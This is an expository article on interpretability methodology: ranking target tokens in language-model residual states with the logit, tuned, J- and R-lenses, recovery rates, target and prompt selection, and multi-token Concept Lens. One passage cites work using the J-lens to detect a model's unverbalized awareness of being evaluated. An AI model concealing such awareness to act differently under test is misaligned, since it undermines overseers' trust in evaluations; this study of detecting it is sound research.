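# Measuring whether a target token ranks highly in a language model's internal states

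## What it means to find a word in a model's internal state

A large language model predicts how a text continues by passing numerical vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors, and the model turns only the final ones into a visible prediction. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, often want to know whether an earlier vector carries a particular word. A common test converts the vector into a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary and checks how high the expected word ranks. Repeating the test over many prompts gives a recovery rate, which is the share of expected words that rank high enough.

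Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) describe an example in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. They gave the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, an unfinished sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The correct ending is "event horizon". To reach it, the model should first identify the object as a black hole, a term that appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. At layer 24, the word "black" was eighth in the sorted list. This counts as finding the word if the rule accepts the first ten entries, but not if it accepts only the first five.

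### Tokens, layers and scores

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens it can read and produce. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. In Llama's vocabulary, "black" is a single token but "black hole" is two, so a list of single tokens could show only the first half of the concept.

The model keeps a vector called the residual stream at every token position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each layer then adds an update. Its attention part brings in information from other positions, and its feed-forward part transforms the information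 already there. In the largest GPT-2, the vector has 1,600 components and passes through 48 layers.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard size (normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits, one raw score per token:

$$z_w = \langle u_w, \mathrm{norm}(h_{\text{final}}) \rangle$$

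Here $h_{\text{final}}$ is the final residual-stream vector, $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $w$, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

An intermediate residual-stream vector has the same number of components as the final one, so an experimenter can multiply it by $W_U$ too. This method, the logit lens, is the simplest kind of lens, which is any fixed rule that turns an intermediate vector into one score for every token. Gong and colleagues got their eighth-place ranking for "black" with a different lens, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which first multiplies the vector by a matrix that estimates how, on average, changes at that layer affect the end of the network.

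### Rank and recovery

Let $s_v$ be the score that a lens gives to token $v$ for one particular state, let $V$ be the vocabulary, and let $w$ be the target token, the one the experimenter expects to find. Its rank is one plus the number of tokens that score higher:

$$\mathrm{rank}(w) = 1 + \left|\{\, v \in V : s_v > s_w \,\}\right|$$

Rank 1 is the top of the list. In the black hole example seven tokens scored above "black", so its rank is 8.

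Under this formula, a token that has the same score as the target does not worsen the target's rank. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020) call this the optimistic rank in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*. They studied programs that try to fill gaps in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts, and found several rules for ties in the published code. The pessimistic rank places the target last among the candidates with the same score. The realistic rank, which they recommend, is the average of the two. Some code sorts the list and uses the target's position, so the rank of a tied target depends on the sorting algorithm.

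Several tokens can easily share a score when a language model runs in bfloat16, a widely used 16-bit format that can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. In the worst case, a broken lens returns the same score for every token, so the optimistic rule puts every target at rank 1 and the experiment looks perfectly successful. The same happens if the arithmetic fails and produces "not a number" values, because a comparison with such a value is always false and the count of higher-scoring tokens stays at zero. Computing the pessimistic rank alongside the optimistic one reveals the constant-score failure, but invalid values need a separate check.

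Counting conventions cause a less obvious error. Most programming languages number the first entry of a sorted list 0, but the formula above starts at 1. The condition "index less than $k$" is therefore the same as "rank at most $k$", and "index at most $k$" accepts one token too many. The extra token makes little difference at $k = 100$, but at $k = 1$ it doubles the number of accepted places. Layer numbers are ambiguous in the same way, since some authors number the first layer 0 and others 1.

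Gurnee and colleagues say that a concept is "recovered at k" if it appears among the top $k$ tokens of the lens output at any layer, at one token position that they chose for each prompt. More generally, an experimenter searches some set $S_i$ of layers $\ell$ and positions $t$ for item $i$, keeps the best rank that the target $w_i$ reaches anywhere in that set, and checks it against the cutoff. The recovery rate over $N$ targets is then

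$$r_i^{*} = \min_{(\ell,t) \in S_i} \mathrm{rank}_{\ell,t}(w_i), \qquad R(k) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\, r_i^{*} \le k \,]$$

where the bracketed term equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Suppose five targets have best ranks of 1, 3, 8, 40 and 2,000. The recovery rate is 20% at $k = 1$, 40% at $k = 5$, 60% at $k = 10$ and 80% at $k = 100$. All four figures describe the same five results, so a recovery rate without its $k$ is close to meaningless. The denominator needs a look too. Some of the prompts that Gurnee and colleagues use have more than one intermediate concept, and their rate is a share of concepts, not of prompts.

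Gurnee and colleagues call this quantity pass@k, Gong and colleagues call it Rank@k, and the knowledge-graph literature calls it Hits@k. The name pass@k can cause confusion because it has an older and better-known meaning in code generation, where a model writes $k$ programs for the same problem and the problem counts as solved if at least one of them passes the tests. A larger $k$ there means more attempts. In a lens measurement, the model runs once without sampling, and a larger $k$ means only that the experimenter reads further down a fixed list. Both scores are averages, but a pass@10 of 60% in one field is not comparable to a pass@10 of 60% in the other.

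The experimenter writes the prompts, fixes a target token for each, and chooses the layers, positions and $k$ before seeing any results. They then run the model on each prompt and save the residual-stream vectors at the chosen layers and positions. Applying the lens to a vector gives every token a score, and the target's rank is one plus the number of tokens that score above it. A target counts as found if its best rank across the prompt's saved vectors is at most $k$. The experimenter then calculates the fraction of targets found and compares it with the fraction expected from states that carry no information about the target.

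### Why ranks and not probabilities

A token's rank can show changes that are hard to see in its probability. Softmax gives every token a probability at every layer, and ranking keeps only their order. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, uses the probabilities instead. It applies the logit lens to a 28-layer model and tracks the target word's probability across layers. All the curves overlap near zero from layer 0 to layer 21 and separate only in the last six layers. The paper concludes that the target "is not yet activated" in the earlier layers. That may be right, but a flat probability curve cannot establish it, because a token could climb from 20,000th place to 20th while its probability stayed below 1%.

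A token's rank is only loosely related to its probability. A token at rank $r$ can have a probability of at most $1/r$, since the tokens ranked above it are at least as probable. "Black" at rank 8 therefore had a probability of at most 0.125, and it may have had far less. Similarly, a token with a probability of 0.01 could have any rank from first to roughly hundredth. *LLM Microscope* (2025) illustrates this with two contexts. After the single word "The", many continuations are plausible, and 0.01 may be the highest probability. After "Harriet Tub", one continuation has nearly all the probability, and a token with 0.01 is far less likely than the top one.

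Probabilities computed at intermediate layers may also be poorly calibrated. Probabilities are well calibrated if events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. Ordinary training optimizes the probabilities at the final layer, not those obtained by applying softmax to the scores at an intermediate layer. The overall scale of those scores can be too large or too small, and softmax is very sensitive to scale. For example, if three tokens have scores of 5, 4 and 2, their probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. Dividing all the scores by five changes the probabilities to about 42%, 35% and 23% but leaves the ranks the same.

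A token's rank stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. Gong and colleagues use this to simplify the J-lens. Softmax preserves the order, and the normalization divides every token's score by the same positive number, so a token's rank depends only on the inner product between the state and one fixed vector for that token. This property also lets experimenters pool ranks from different layers and prompts, since, as Berrendorf and colleagues point out, ranking requires scores to be comparable only within one list of candidates.

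Changes to the scoring rule can alter ranks if they affect tokens differently. The rows of $W_U$ vary in length, and a token with a long row tends to get more extreme scores. Gong and colleagues use two rankings of the vocabulary. One keeps the row lengths, as the ordinary J-lens does. The other divides each row by its length, so that scores for single tokens are comparable with scores for the multi-token concepts they add to the list. The same token can rank differently in the two lists even though the internal state is identical. Anyone comparing published ranks therefore has to check that the scoring rules match, including whether they divide rows by their length.

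Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. A target in second place has rank 2 whether its probability is almost equal to the leader's or a million times smaller. This matters most in the middle of the list, where scores tend to be close together. If several hundred tokens have nearly the same score, a trivial change to the prompt could move a target from rank 8 to rank 200, whereas another target at rank 8 might score far above every token below it. The recovery rate discards even more information, because with a cutoff of 10, targets at rank 11 and rank 40,000 both count as failures. *LLM Microscope* supplements the rank at each layer with the entropy (how spread out the distribution is) and the cross-entropy (how little probability the target gets). A simple precaution in a recovery experiment is to save the target's score and the score at the cutoff along with the rank.

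### The logit lens of 2020

Reading intermediate states as ranked lists of tokens became widely known through *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by nostalgebraist on the forum LessWrong. The post applied the output step of the largest GPT-2 model to its intermediate layers. It is now mainly of historical interest, but much later work followed the format of its plots, which are grids with layers on one axis and token positions on the other. The input text for the plots came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

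In the first set of plots, each cell showed the top token at that layer, with a colour for its logit. The early top tokens were often wrong but plausible. For example, after "model with 175", the top token was "million" in the middle layers and a comma in the final layers, while the true continuation was "billion". A second set showed the rank of the final answer at each layer, because a layer that does not yet rank it first may still have it in the top 3 or top 10, which is a large narrowing from 50,257 candidates. A third set measured the divergence between each layer's whole distribution and the final one.

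Nostalgebraist's main observation was that the distributions converge gradually and often come close to the final one long before the last layer. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, then came guesses of roughly the right part of speech, then better guesses. There were exceptions, such as the rare word "plasma", which ranked very low until the very last layers even though it appeared in the prompt and the text called for repeating it. Nostalgebraist described the lens as showing only some of what is going on inside the model. A commenter later pointed to a paper on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, that had used essentially the same technique a few months before the post.

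A more recent forum post, *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, measures the convergence over 60 prompts. At each of the eleven layers tested, the median logit-lens rank of the token that GPT-2 finally chose was between 1 and 43, though the rank may have been much worse on single prompts. The logit lens works less well on newer and larger models. Gurnee and colleagues found that on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it gives mostly uninterpretable fragments in the earlier layers, though they still call it very useful in the later ones.

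Nostalgebraist's 2020 post plotted the rank of the model's own final top guess, not the rank of the true next word. Such a plot shows how early the output takes shape, and its target comes from the model's last layer. The rank of "black" differs because "black hole" never reaches the output. No layer supplies it as a target, so the experimenter has to choose it beforehand from the meaning of the sentence alone.

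## Choosing the target token and the test prompts

A prompt can have several reasonable target tokens. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial that runs the J-lens on the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B, uses the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"). The model's most probable next token is "année" (year), at 67%. The correct answer, "automne" (autumn), comes fourth, at 2.3%. In the middle layers, the J-lens also ranks the English word "season" near the top. Both the rank and what it measures therefore depend on which of these words the experimenter chooses as the target.

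### Four kinds of target

The model's own next token, which nostalgebraist used in the 2020 plots, is the easiest target to define because the model supplies it. The logit lens always ranks this token first at the last layer, where its scores are the model's actual output, so the recovery rate is informative only at earlier layers.

The correct answer depends on the facts, not on what the model predicts. At the last layer, its recovery rate is the share of prompts for which the model ranks that answer among its top $k$ tokens. A low rate may mean that the lens works badly or that the model doesn't know the answer. In the French example, the model's most likely output is "année", but "automne" still counts as found at the last layer with a cutoff of 5, though not with a cutoff of 3.

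An intermediate concept is something the model has to work out on the way to its answer. Gurnee and colleagues use the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer "8", the model should first identify the animal as a spider. "Spider" appears in Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-lens lists at intermediate layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word.

The experimenter can also tell the model to think about a concept during an unrelated task. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting that hung crookedly. They read the J-lens in the middle of "crookedly" and found "orange" at the top of the list across a range of layers. In another version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. "Nine" appeared at earlier layers and "seven" at later ones. The instruction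 determines the target, but the model can copy the sentence without following it, so a missing target may mean that the model did not follow the instruction.

### Keeping the target out of the prompt and the output

A target word that appears in the prompt may rank highly in an internal state only because it is there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with some prompts that told the model to focus on a concept while copying text and others that merely mentioned the concept. A trial succeeded if the target reached rank 1 at any layer and position. For categories and arithmetic, mentioning the concept was enough on most trials, and the instruction to focus raised the success rate only a little. The rate was close to zero when the prompt did neither. Comparing the focus instruction only with this baseline would greatly overstate how much deliberate control the model showed.

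A target can appear in the prompt without invalidating the test if its alternatives appear there too. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the model read a history of choices between A and B and had to decide whether to repeat the last choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that suited the latest outcome was strongly present in the J-lens list. If the list had only reflected the prompt's wording, both should have been strongly present.

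Targets that match the output cause a different problem, because a lens can find them by predicting the model's eventual output. Gurnee and colleagues show this with a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose intermediate concept is Mars. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output, gave "red" from layer 38 onward on a scale where the last layer is 100. It would look excellent if the target were "red" but much worse if the target were "Mars", which appears only lower down its lists.

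An automatic check can catch most prompts that leak the target. Gong and colleagues searched each of their prompts for the complete target phrase, ignoring capitalization, and found no matches. This search would miss a prompt that contained "hole" when the target was "black hole", so they also told GPT-5.5, which wrote the prompts, not to use any part of a name that would give it away.

A prompt can also leak the target through translation. In the French example, the prompt contains "saison" and "été", the French words for "season" and "summer". Finding "season" near the top is interesting because the model has moved from French to English, but the model did not have to infer anything about the calendar. If an experimenter accepts translations as matches, the check for leaks has to cover translations too.

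### The six prompt sets of Gurnee and colleagues

To compare lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts: multihop, association, multilingual, order of operations, poetry and typo. In each prompt the model must compute a known concept that is neither in the input nor identical to the predicted output. All the concepts are single-token words, and each prompt has one reading position.

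The prompts are synthetic. Anthropic released them with the paper's companion code, *jacobian-lens*, under a licence that allows reuse. The table below shows the type of problem in each set, using examples that may not come from the sets themselves. The multihop example is the sample prompt in the code's documentation, and Gurnee and colleagues discuss the multilingual, arithmetic and poetry examples in their paper. The association and typo examples are invented, and the position for the multilingual example is a suggestion.

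| Set | Example | Target | Position to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" | Italy | "boot", the second-to-last token |
| Association | "She packed a towel, sunscreen and a bucket for the sand" | beach | "sand", just before the period |
| Multilingual | A question in Chinese asking for the opposite of 小 (small) | big | the last token before the answer |
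| Order of operations | "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" | 21 and 42 | the equals sign |
| Poetry | "The soldier marched into the night," followed by a rhyming line | fight | the end of the first line |
| Typo | "My new comptuer" | computer | the last fragment of the misspelled word |

The position matters because the same vector also carries information about the next token. At the end of a multihop prompt, the next token is the answer, which is closely related to the intermediate concept. In the association and poetry sets, the next token at the chosen position is only a period or a line break. This gives no advantage to a lens that mostly predicts the next token, so these two sets are a harder test.

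The typo set depends on how the model splits a misspelled word. *Tracing Typos in LLMs*, a blog post about how a model repairs spelling mistakes, gives the example of a misspelling of "computer" that is split into the tokens "com", "pt" and "uer". It hypothesizes that one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, carries the first two fragments to the position of the third. If so, only the vector at "uer" has all the pieces of the word, and "com" would be too early a position to apply a lens.

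Poetry doesn't quite fit the rule about the output. Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet in the table with "Prepared to face the coming fight", so the target appears in the text several words after the position where the experimenter looks for it. The model could also have picked "light" or "sight", so an experimenter who fixes "fight" in advance is guessing the rhyme. Taking the target from the finished couplet removes the guess, but the experiment then tests for a word the model outputs later. Association prompts are similarly open-ended. A towel and sunscreen might suggest "holiday" or "sea" as easily as "beach", but a strict scorer looking for "beach" would count the other two as failures.

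### When the model takes a different route

The experimenter works out the intermediate step from the logic of the question, but the model may reach the answer another way. A large model may have seen the whole question during training and recall the answer directly. In the arithmetic example, it could multiply out the bracket and add 8, 34 and 7, which gives 49 without producing 21 or 42. For this prompt, Gurnee and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 followed the expected order. The number 21 reached rank 1 first, 42 followed about eight layers later on the 100-point scale, and 49 reached rank 1 only in the final layers.

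The model may also use information without representing it as a word. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages with lines of a fixed width. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no number tokens appeared in the J-lens lists. When they asked it how long the lines were, numbers appeared at many positions. Someone who chose "forty" as the target and tested only the continuation task would not have found it in the lists, even though the model was plainly using the line length.

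The wording of a prompt can have a large effect too. Gong and colleagues rewrote 1,518 of their prompts in three forms that kept the concepts, relations and answers the same. One was a direct question, one gave the description first, and one told the model to identify the answer from a description. They then checked whether the first token of the hidden concept reached the J-lens top 10:

| Model | Question | Description first | Identify from description |
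|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3% | 19% | 11% |

No form was best for all three models. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the expected concept under these prompts. Alternatively, it might form the concept at a token position they did not read. Researchers who compare models using only one wording could mistake the effect of that wording for a difference in what the models represent.

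Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a model is not guaranteed to represent the concept a prompt implies. An experimenter can narrow the uncertainty by recording whether the model answered each prompt correctly. If it answered incorrectly, a missing intermediate concept is hardly a failure of the lens. But dropping those prompts changes the denominator of the recovery rate, and can make two models incomparable by leaving each with a different set of questions. Experimenters can avoid choosing whether to drop them by reporting the recovery rate both for all prompts and for correctly answered ones.

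### Deciding what counts as a match

Once the experimenter has picked a concept, they still have to decide which vocabulary entries express it. Many tokenizers include the preceding space in a token, so " evaluation" and "evaluation" are separate entries with separate scores, and " Evaluation" is a third. If $A$ is the set of tokens that the experimenter accepts, the concept's rank is the best rank of any of them:

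$$\mathrm{rank}(A) = \min_{w \in A} \mathrm{rank}(w)$$

Adding a token to $A$ can improve this rank but never worsen it, so loosening the matching rule never lowers the recovery rate. It also gives a state with no relevant information more chances to match by accident.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the J-lens to look for signs that a model represents its situation as a test, and defines several token sets for this concept. The smallest contains only "evaluation" with a leading space. The next adds the form without a space, and a third also includes the capitalized form. A much longer list includes words such as "exam", "audit", "fake" and "placeholder". Unlike the spelling variants, these words change what is being measured. "Placeholder" could rank highly because the model is reading a template with blanks to fill in, whether or not it represents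 the situation as a test.

The French example shows that a leading space in the target token can change the result. The natural continuation after the apostrophe in "l'" has no leading space, and "automne" without the space ranks fourth at the last layer. *The Jacobian lens* tracks words with a leading space, but the tokenizer splits " automne", so only the fragment " autom" is tracked. The best rank shown for that fragment at any layer is 999. The English " autumn" reached rank 9 at a middle-to-late layer. At $k = 10$, the same run therefore counts as a success if the rule accepts " autumn" or "automne", but as a failure if it accepts only " autom".

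The target token's language matters most in translation tasks. Wendler, Veselovsky, Monea and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama-2 models. In one example, the model has to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The final layers correctly rank 花 first, but intermediate layers give the English "flower", which does not appear in the prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that one of those intermediate layers ranks "flower" 1st and 花 400th. That layer counts as a failure at $k = 10$ if the rule accepts only the Chinese character, but as a success at $k = 1$ if the rule accepts the word in any language.

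Both rules are defensible because they measure different things. Accepting only 花 measures how early the model's answer appears, while accepting only "flower" tests whether the model passes through an English word on the way. Accepting either word shows that the meaning is present somewhere but doesn't distinguish an intermediate concept from the output. Wendler and colleagues scored each language separately, adding up the probabilities of every token that could begin the correct word, with or without a leading space. This works for probabilities, but it would be a very loose rule for ranks, because a fragment such as "fl" could begin hundreds of unrelated words.

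The experimenter also has to decide which synonyms and near misses count as the target. For the Chinese question about the opposite of "small", Gurnee and colleagues found both "big" and "bigger" in the J-lens list. When Sonnet 4.5 had to count the characters in a 40-character line, "forty" appeared along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". It is reasonable to treat "forty" and "40" as equivalent, but accepting 39 would change the test to whether the model has a rough idea of the length. The experimenter should write down the accepted forms before running the model, because it is easy to find a word that seems close enough after seeing the list.

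### Concepts that span several tokens

Gurnee and colleagues used only single-token targets in their six sets, which is the simplest solution but excludes many names and technical terms. Tokenizers also differ, so a word that is one token in one model may be two in another, and anyone comparing models has to check the targets against each vocabulary.

The first token of a longer concept is a poor target because other words and phrases can start with the same token. If "black" reaches the top 10, it could come from "black coffee" or "blackmail" rather than "black hole". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for AI safety, makes the same point about "photo", which might be the start of "photoperiodism" (how organisms respond to day length) or of many other words. Averaging the vectors of all the concept's tokens doesn't solve the problem either, because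 "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same average. On 126 multihop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens's top-10 rate dropped sharply as the concepts grew from one token to four, and that averaging the separate tokens' scores did not help.

A first token can still be a useful clue. When Gong and colleagues gave models the original prompt plus the correct first token, the models produced the rest of the concept exactly in 89.9% of cases. That result doesn't show that the internal state contained the whole phrase, because the prompt already describes a black hole and the model may be able to work out the name from the description. Testing for the whole phrase requires comparing all of it with the internal state.

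Concept Lens, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, does this in two stages. The first stage takes tokens from various parts of the J-lens list. For each token, it adds a short text after the original prompt that presents the token as the first token of a concept the model is thinking of. The model then completes the phrase, so "black" might lead to "black hole", and the method keeps the most likely completions as candidates.

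The second stage scores each candidate without using the probability that the model gave it in the first stage. It inserts the phrase $C$ into a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris." Since the continuation is always the same, any systematic change in the model's states there should come from the phrase. The method averages these changes to get a vector for the concept:

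$$v_C = \sum_{t \in T} \alpha_t \,\bigl(h_t(C) - \mu_t\bigr)$$

Here $T$ is a set of positions in the sentence about Paris, $h_t(C)$ is the state at position $t$ when the text contains $C$, and $\mu_t$ is the usual state at that position. The weights $\alpha_t$ sum to one. Gong and colleagues set them using 300 single-token words, for which the J-lens provides a comparison vector. If $v_C$ comes from a different layer than the state under study, a further step finds the vector at that state's layer that has nearly the same effect under the J-lens.

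The method then compares the direction of the concept's vector with the internal state $h$:

$$G_C(h) = m_U \,\bigl\langle \mathrm{unit}(N(J v_C)),\; N(J h) \bigr\rangle$$

$J$ is the J-lens matrix for that layer, $N$ is the model's final normalization, and "unit" rescales a vector to length one. The constant $m_U$ is the median length of the rows of the unembedding matrix. The same formula scores ordinary tokens, with their row of the unembedding matrix in place of $N(J v_C)$, so phrases and tokens are ranked together. In the black hole example, the complete phrase ranked first, whereas the ordinary J-lens ranked "black" eighth.

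Gong and colleagues tested the vectors on 500 other words that are single tokens in all five of their models. They split each word into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and checked which of the 500 original J-lens vectors was closest to the new one. The closest vector belonged to the correct word for 98.0% to 99.8% of words, depending on the model. Using only the first piece, or averaging the two pieces, gave the correct word at most 66.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the vectors preserve a word's identity when its token boundaries change. It is weaker evidence about phrases such as "black hole", which have no single-token vector to compare against.

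The main test used 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts, arranged in pairs that ask for the same relation but require different concepts. Each hidden concept has two to four tokens in all five models, which range from 8 to 70 billion parameters. A target counts as recovered if it reaches the top 10 at any layer in a band fixed beforehand. Concept Lens was run with the J-lens and with the R-lens, a variant that *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) introduced. The R-lens traces effects back through the network differently, to give clearer lists at early layers.

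Averaged over the five models, Rank@10 was 36.6% with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. Template Lens, an earlier method from Gurnee and colleagues, reached 21.7%. For each entry in a fixed list of words and phrases, it builds a vector by averaging the model's states at the end of passages that the entry would naturally complete. Gong and colleagues used a list of 38,400 entries, about three times as many as the original.

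### Separating coverage from ranking

A method can miss a phrase because it never considered the phrase or because it gave the phrase a low score. Gong and colleagues measure the first part as coverage, which is the share of prompts for which the target is among the candidates at any layer in the band. A phrase can't reach the top 10 unless it is a candidate, so the recovery rate is a product:

$$P(\text{rank} \le 10) = P(\text{candidate}) \times P(\text{rank} \le 10 \mid \text{candidate})$$

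For Llama-3.1-8B with the J-lens, coverage was 49.2% and Rank@10 was 44.3%. Dividing the second by the first gives a conditional recovery of 90%. Concept Lens proposed the right phrase for about 1,181 of the 2,400 prompts and ranked it in the top 10 for about 1,063 of those. The table gives the same calculation for all five models. Its last column gives the results with the correct phrase added to the candidates at every layer.

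| Model (with J-lens) | Coverage | Conditional recovery | Rank@10 | Rank@10 with target supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2% | 90% | 44.3% | 91.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4% | 93% | 37.4% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% | 76% | 31.5% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1% | 77% | 23.1% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4% | 82% | 46.5% | 83.3% |

Coverage is the main bottleneck. On Llama-3.1-8B, perfect scoring of the same candidates would raise Rank@10 from 44.3% to only 49.2%, whereas supplying the missing candidates raises it to 91.9%. Most of the R-lens's advantage over the J-lens also comes from coverage, which averages about 62% across the models for the R-lens and 44% for the J-lens.

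Conditional recovery can differ from the result with the target supplied, and the gap is largest for Qwen3-14B. This is probably because a phrase counts as covered even if the method proposes it at only one layer, which may not be the layer where it would score best. Supplying the phrase everywhere avoids this problem, but it also adds targets that the method never proposed. Those may be harder to rank, which could explain why Gemma-3-12B does slightly worse with the target supplied.

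The split can change which method looks better. On Llama-3.3-70B, Template Lens recovered 23.5% of targets, about half as many as Concept Lens with the J-lens. But its list contained only 25.7% of the targets, so its conditional recovery was 91%, compared with 82% for Concept Lens. The low overall score of Template Lens therefore mostly reflects a short list, although the two conditional rates describe different sets of phrases, and those in a prepared list may be easier. Gurnee and colleagues' six sets have full coverage by design, since every target is a vocabulary token, so a high recovery rate on them does not show how well the same lens would do with a phrase like "black hole".

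## Projecting an internal state onto the vocabulary

Once an experimenter has a target token and a saved residual-stream vector, a lens connects the two by scoring every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, tuned lens, J-lens and R-lens all do this in much the same way. Each multiplies the vector by a matrix, and the tuned lens also adds an offset. The model's own final normalization and unembedding then turn the result into scores. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give a general formula for trained lenses that fits the other lenses too:

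$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M_\ell h + b_\ell)\bigr)$$

The lenses differ only in the matrix $M_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ that they use at layer $\ell$:

| Lens | Matrix | Offset | How to get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity (leaves the vector unchanged) | None | Nothing to fit |
| Tuned lens | Learned | Learned | Train them to match the model's final output |
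| J-lens | Average derivative of late-layer states | None | Run backward passes on sample text |
| R-lens | The same, with altered derivative rules | None | Run altered backward passes on sample text |

### The logit lens

The final vector is the intermediate vector plus the updates from all the remaining layers:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_\ell + \sum_{j>\ell} F_j$$

Here $F_j$ is the update from layer $j$. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting all these updates to zero. The lens scores the intermediate vector as if the model had ended at the layer that produced it.

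This projection works only if a direction in the vector means the same thing at layer $\ell$ as at the last layer, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$. The assumption is therefore safest near the end of the network, where few updates remain to be added.

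Belrose and colleagues found several signs that the logit lens fails at earlier layers. The farther apart two layers were, the more they differed in which components of the internal state varied together. The lens also favoured some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, they averaged the lens's probabilities over many passages and compared the result with the average of the model's final output probabilities. The gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family. A target that the lens favours everywhere can therefore rank highly on an unrelated prompt.

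On two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token at that position in more than half the layers. An experimenter who reads a position where the target itself appears in the input could therefore get a perfect score from a lens that only repeats the input.

The logit lens needs no fitting, and scoring one vector takes about $2dV$ arithmetic operations, where $d$ is the length of the vector and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. For GPT-2-medium, that is about 103 million. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a forum post about the engineering demands of these methods, estimates that scoring the full vocabulary at one layer adds 17% to the computation needed to process a token. The extra computation matters for continuous monitoring but not for a recovery experiment with a few positions per prompt. Scoring only a short watchlist of words takes far less computation, but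 finding a target's rank in the vocabulary requires every token's score.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct two of these problems. The remaining layers may add updates that are far from zero on average, so the lens adds a learned offset $b_\ell$ in their place. Directions also change from layer to layer, so it multiplies the vector by a learned matrix $A_\ell$:

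$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence from the model's final distribution $p$ to the lens's distribution $q_\ell$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell) = \sum_{v \in V} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Training leaves the language model unchanged and uses its output as the correct answer, so it needs no labeled data. The matrix starts as the identity and the offset starts at zero, so an untrained tuned lens is exactly the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens.

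The tuned lens is trained to read an intermediate vector by predicting the model's eventual output. In the Mars example, training therefore penalizes the lens for giving probability to "Mars" instead of "red", even if the vector clearly represents Mars.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) still uses the original recipe for models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, with the same number of steps and tokens per step but a lower learning rate. The recipe is harder to apply to larger models because each matrix has $d^2$ entries, or about 67 million in Llama-3.3-70B, where $d$ is 8,192. Calculating the KL divergence also requires a probability for every vocabulary entry at every training position, which uses a lot of memory.

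Pettyjohn and colleagues reduce both costs. They write the matrix as the identity plus a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$M_\ell = I + \frac{\alpha}{r} B_\ell A_\ell$$

$B_\ell$ has $r$ columns, $A_\ell$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With $r = 64$, the number of learned values per lens in Llama-3.3-70B falls from 67 million to about 1 million. This reduction made it possible to train 482 lenses on that model, covering the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts as well as the residual stream. A run of eight training steps on a 405-billion-parameter model showed that training at that scale is possible, but it didn't produce a finished lens.

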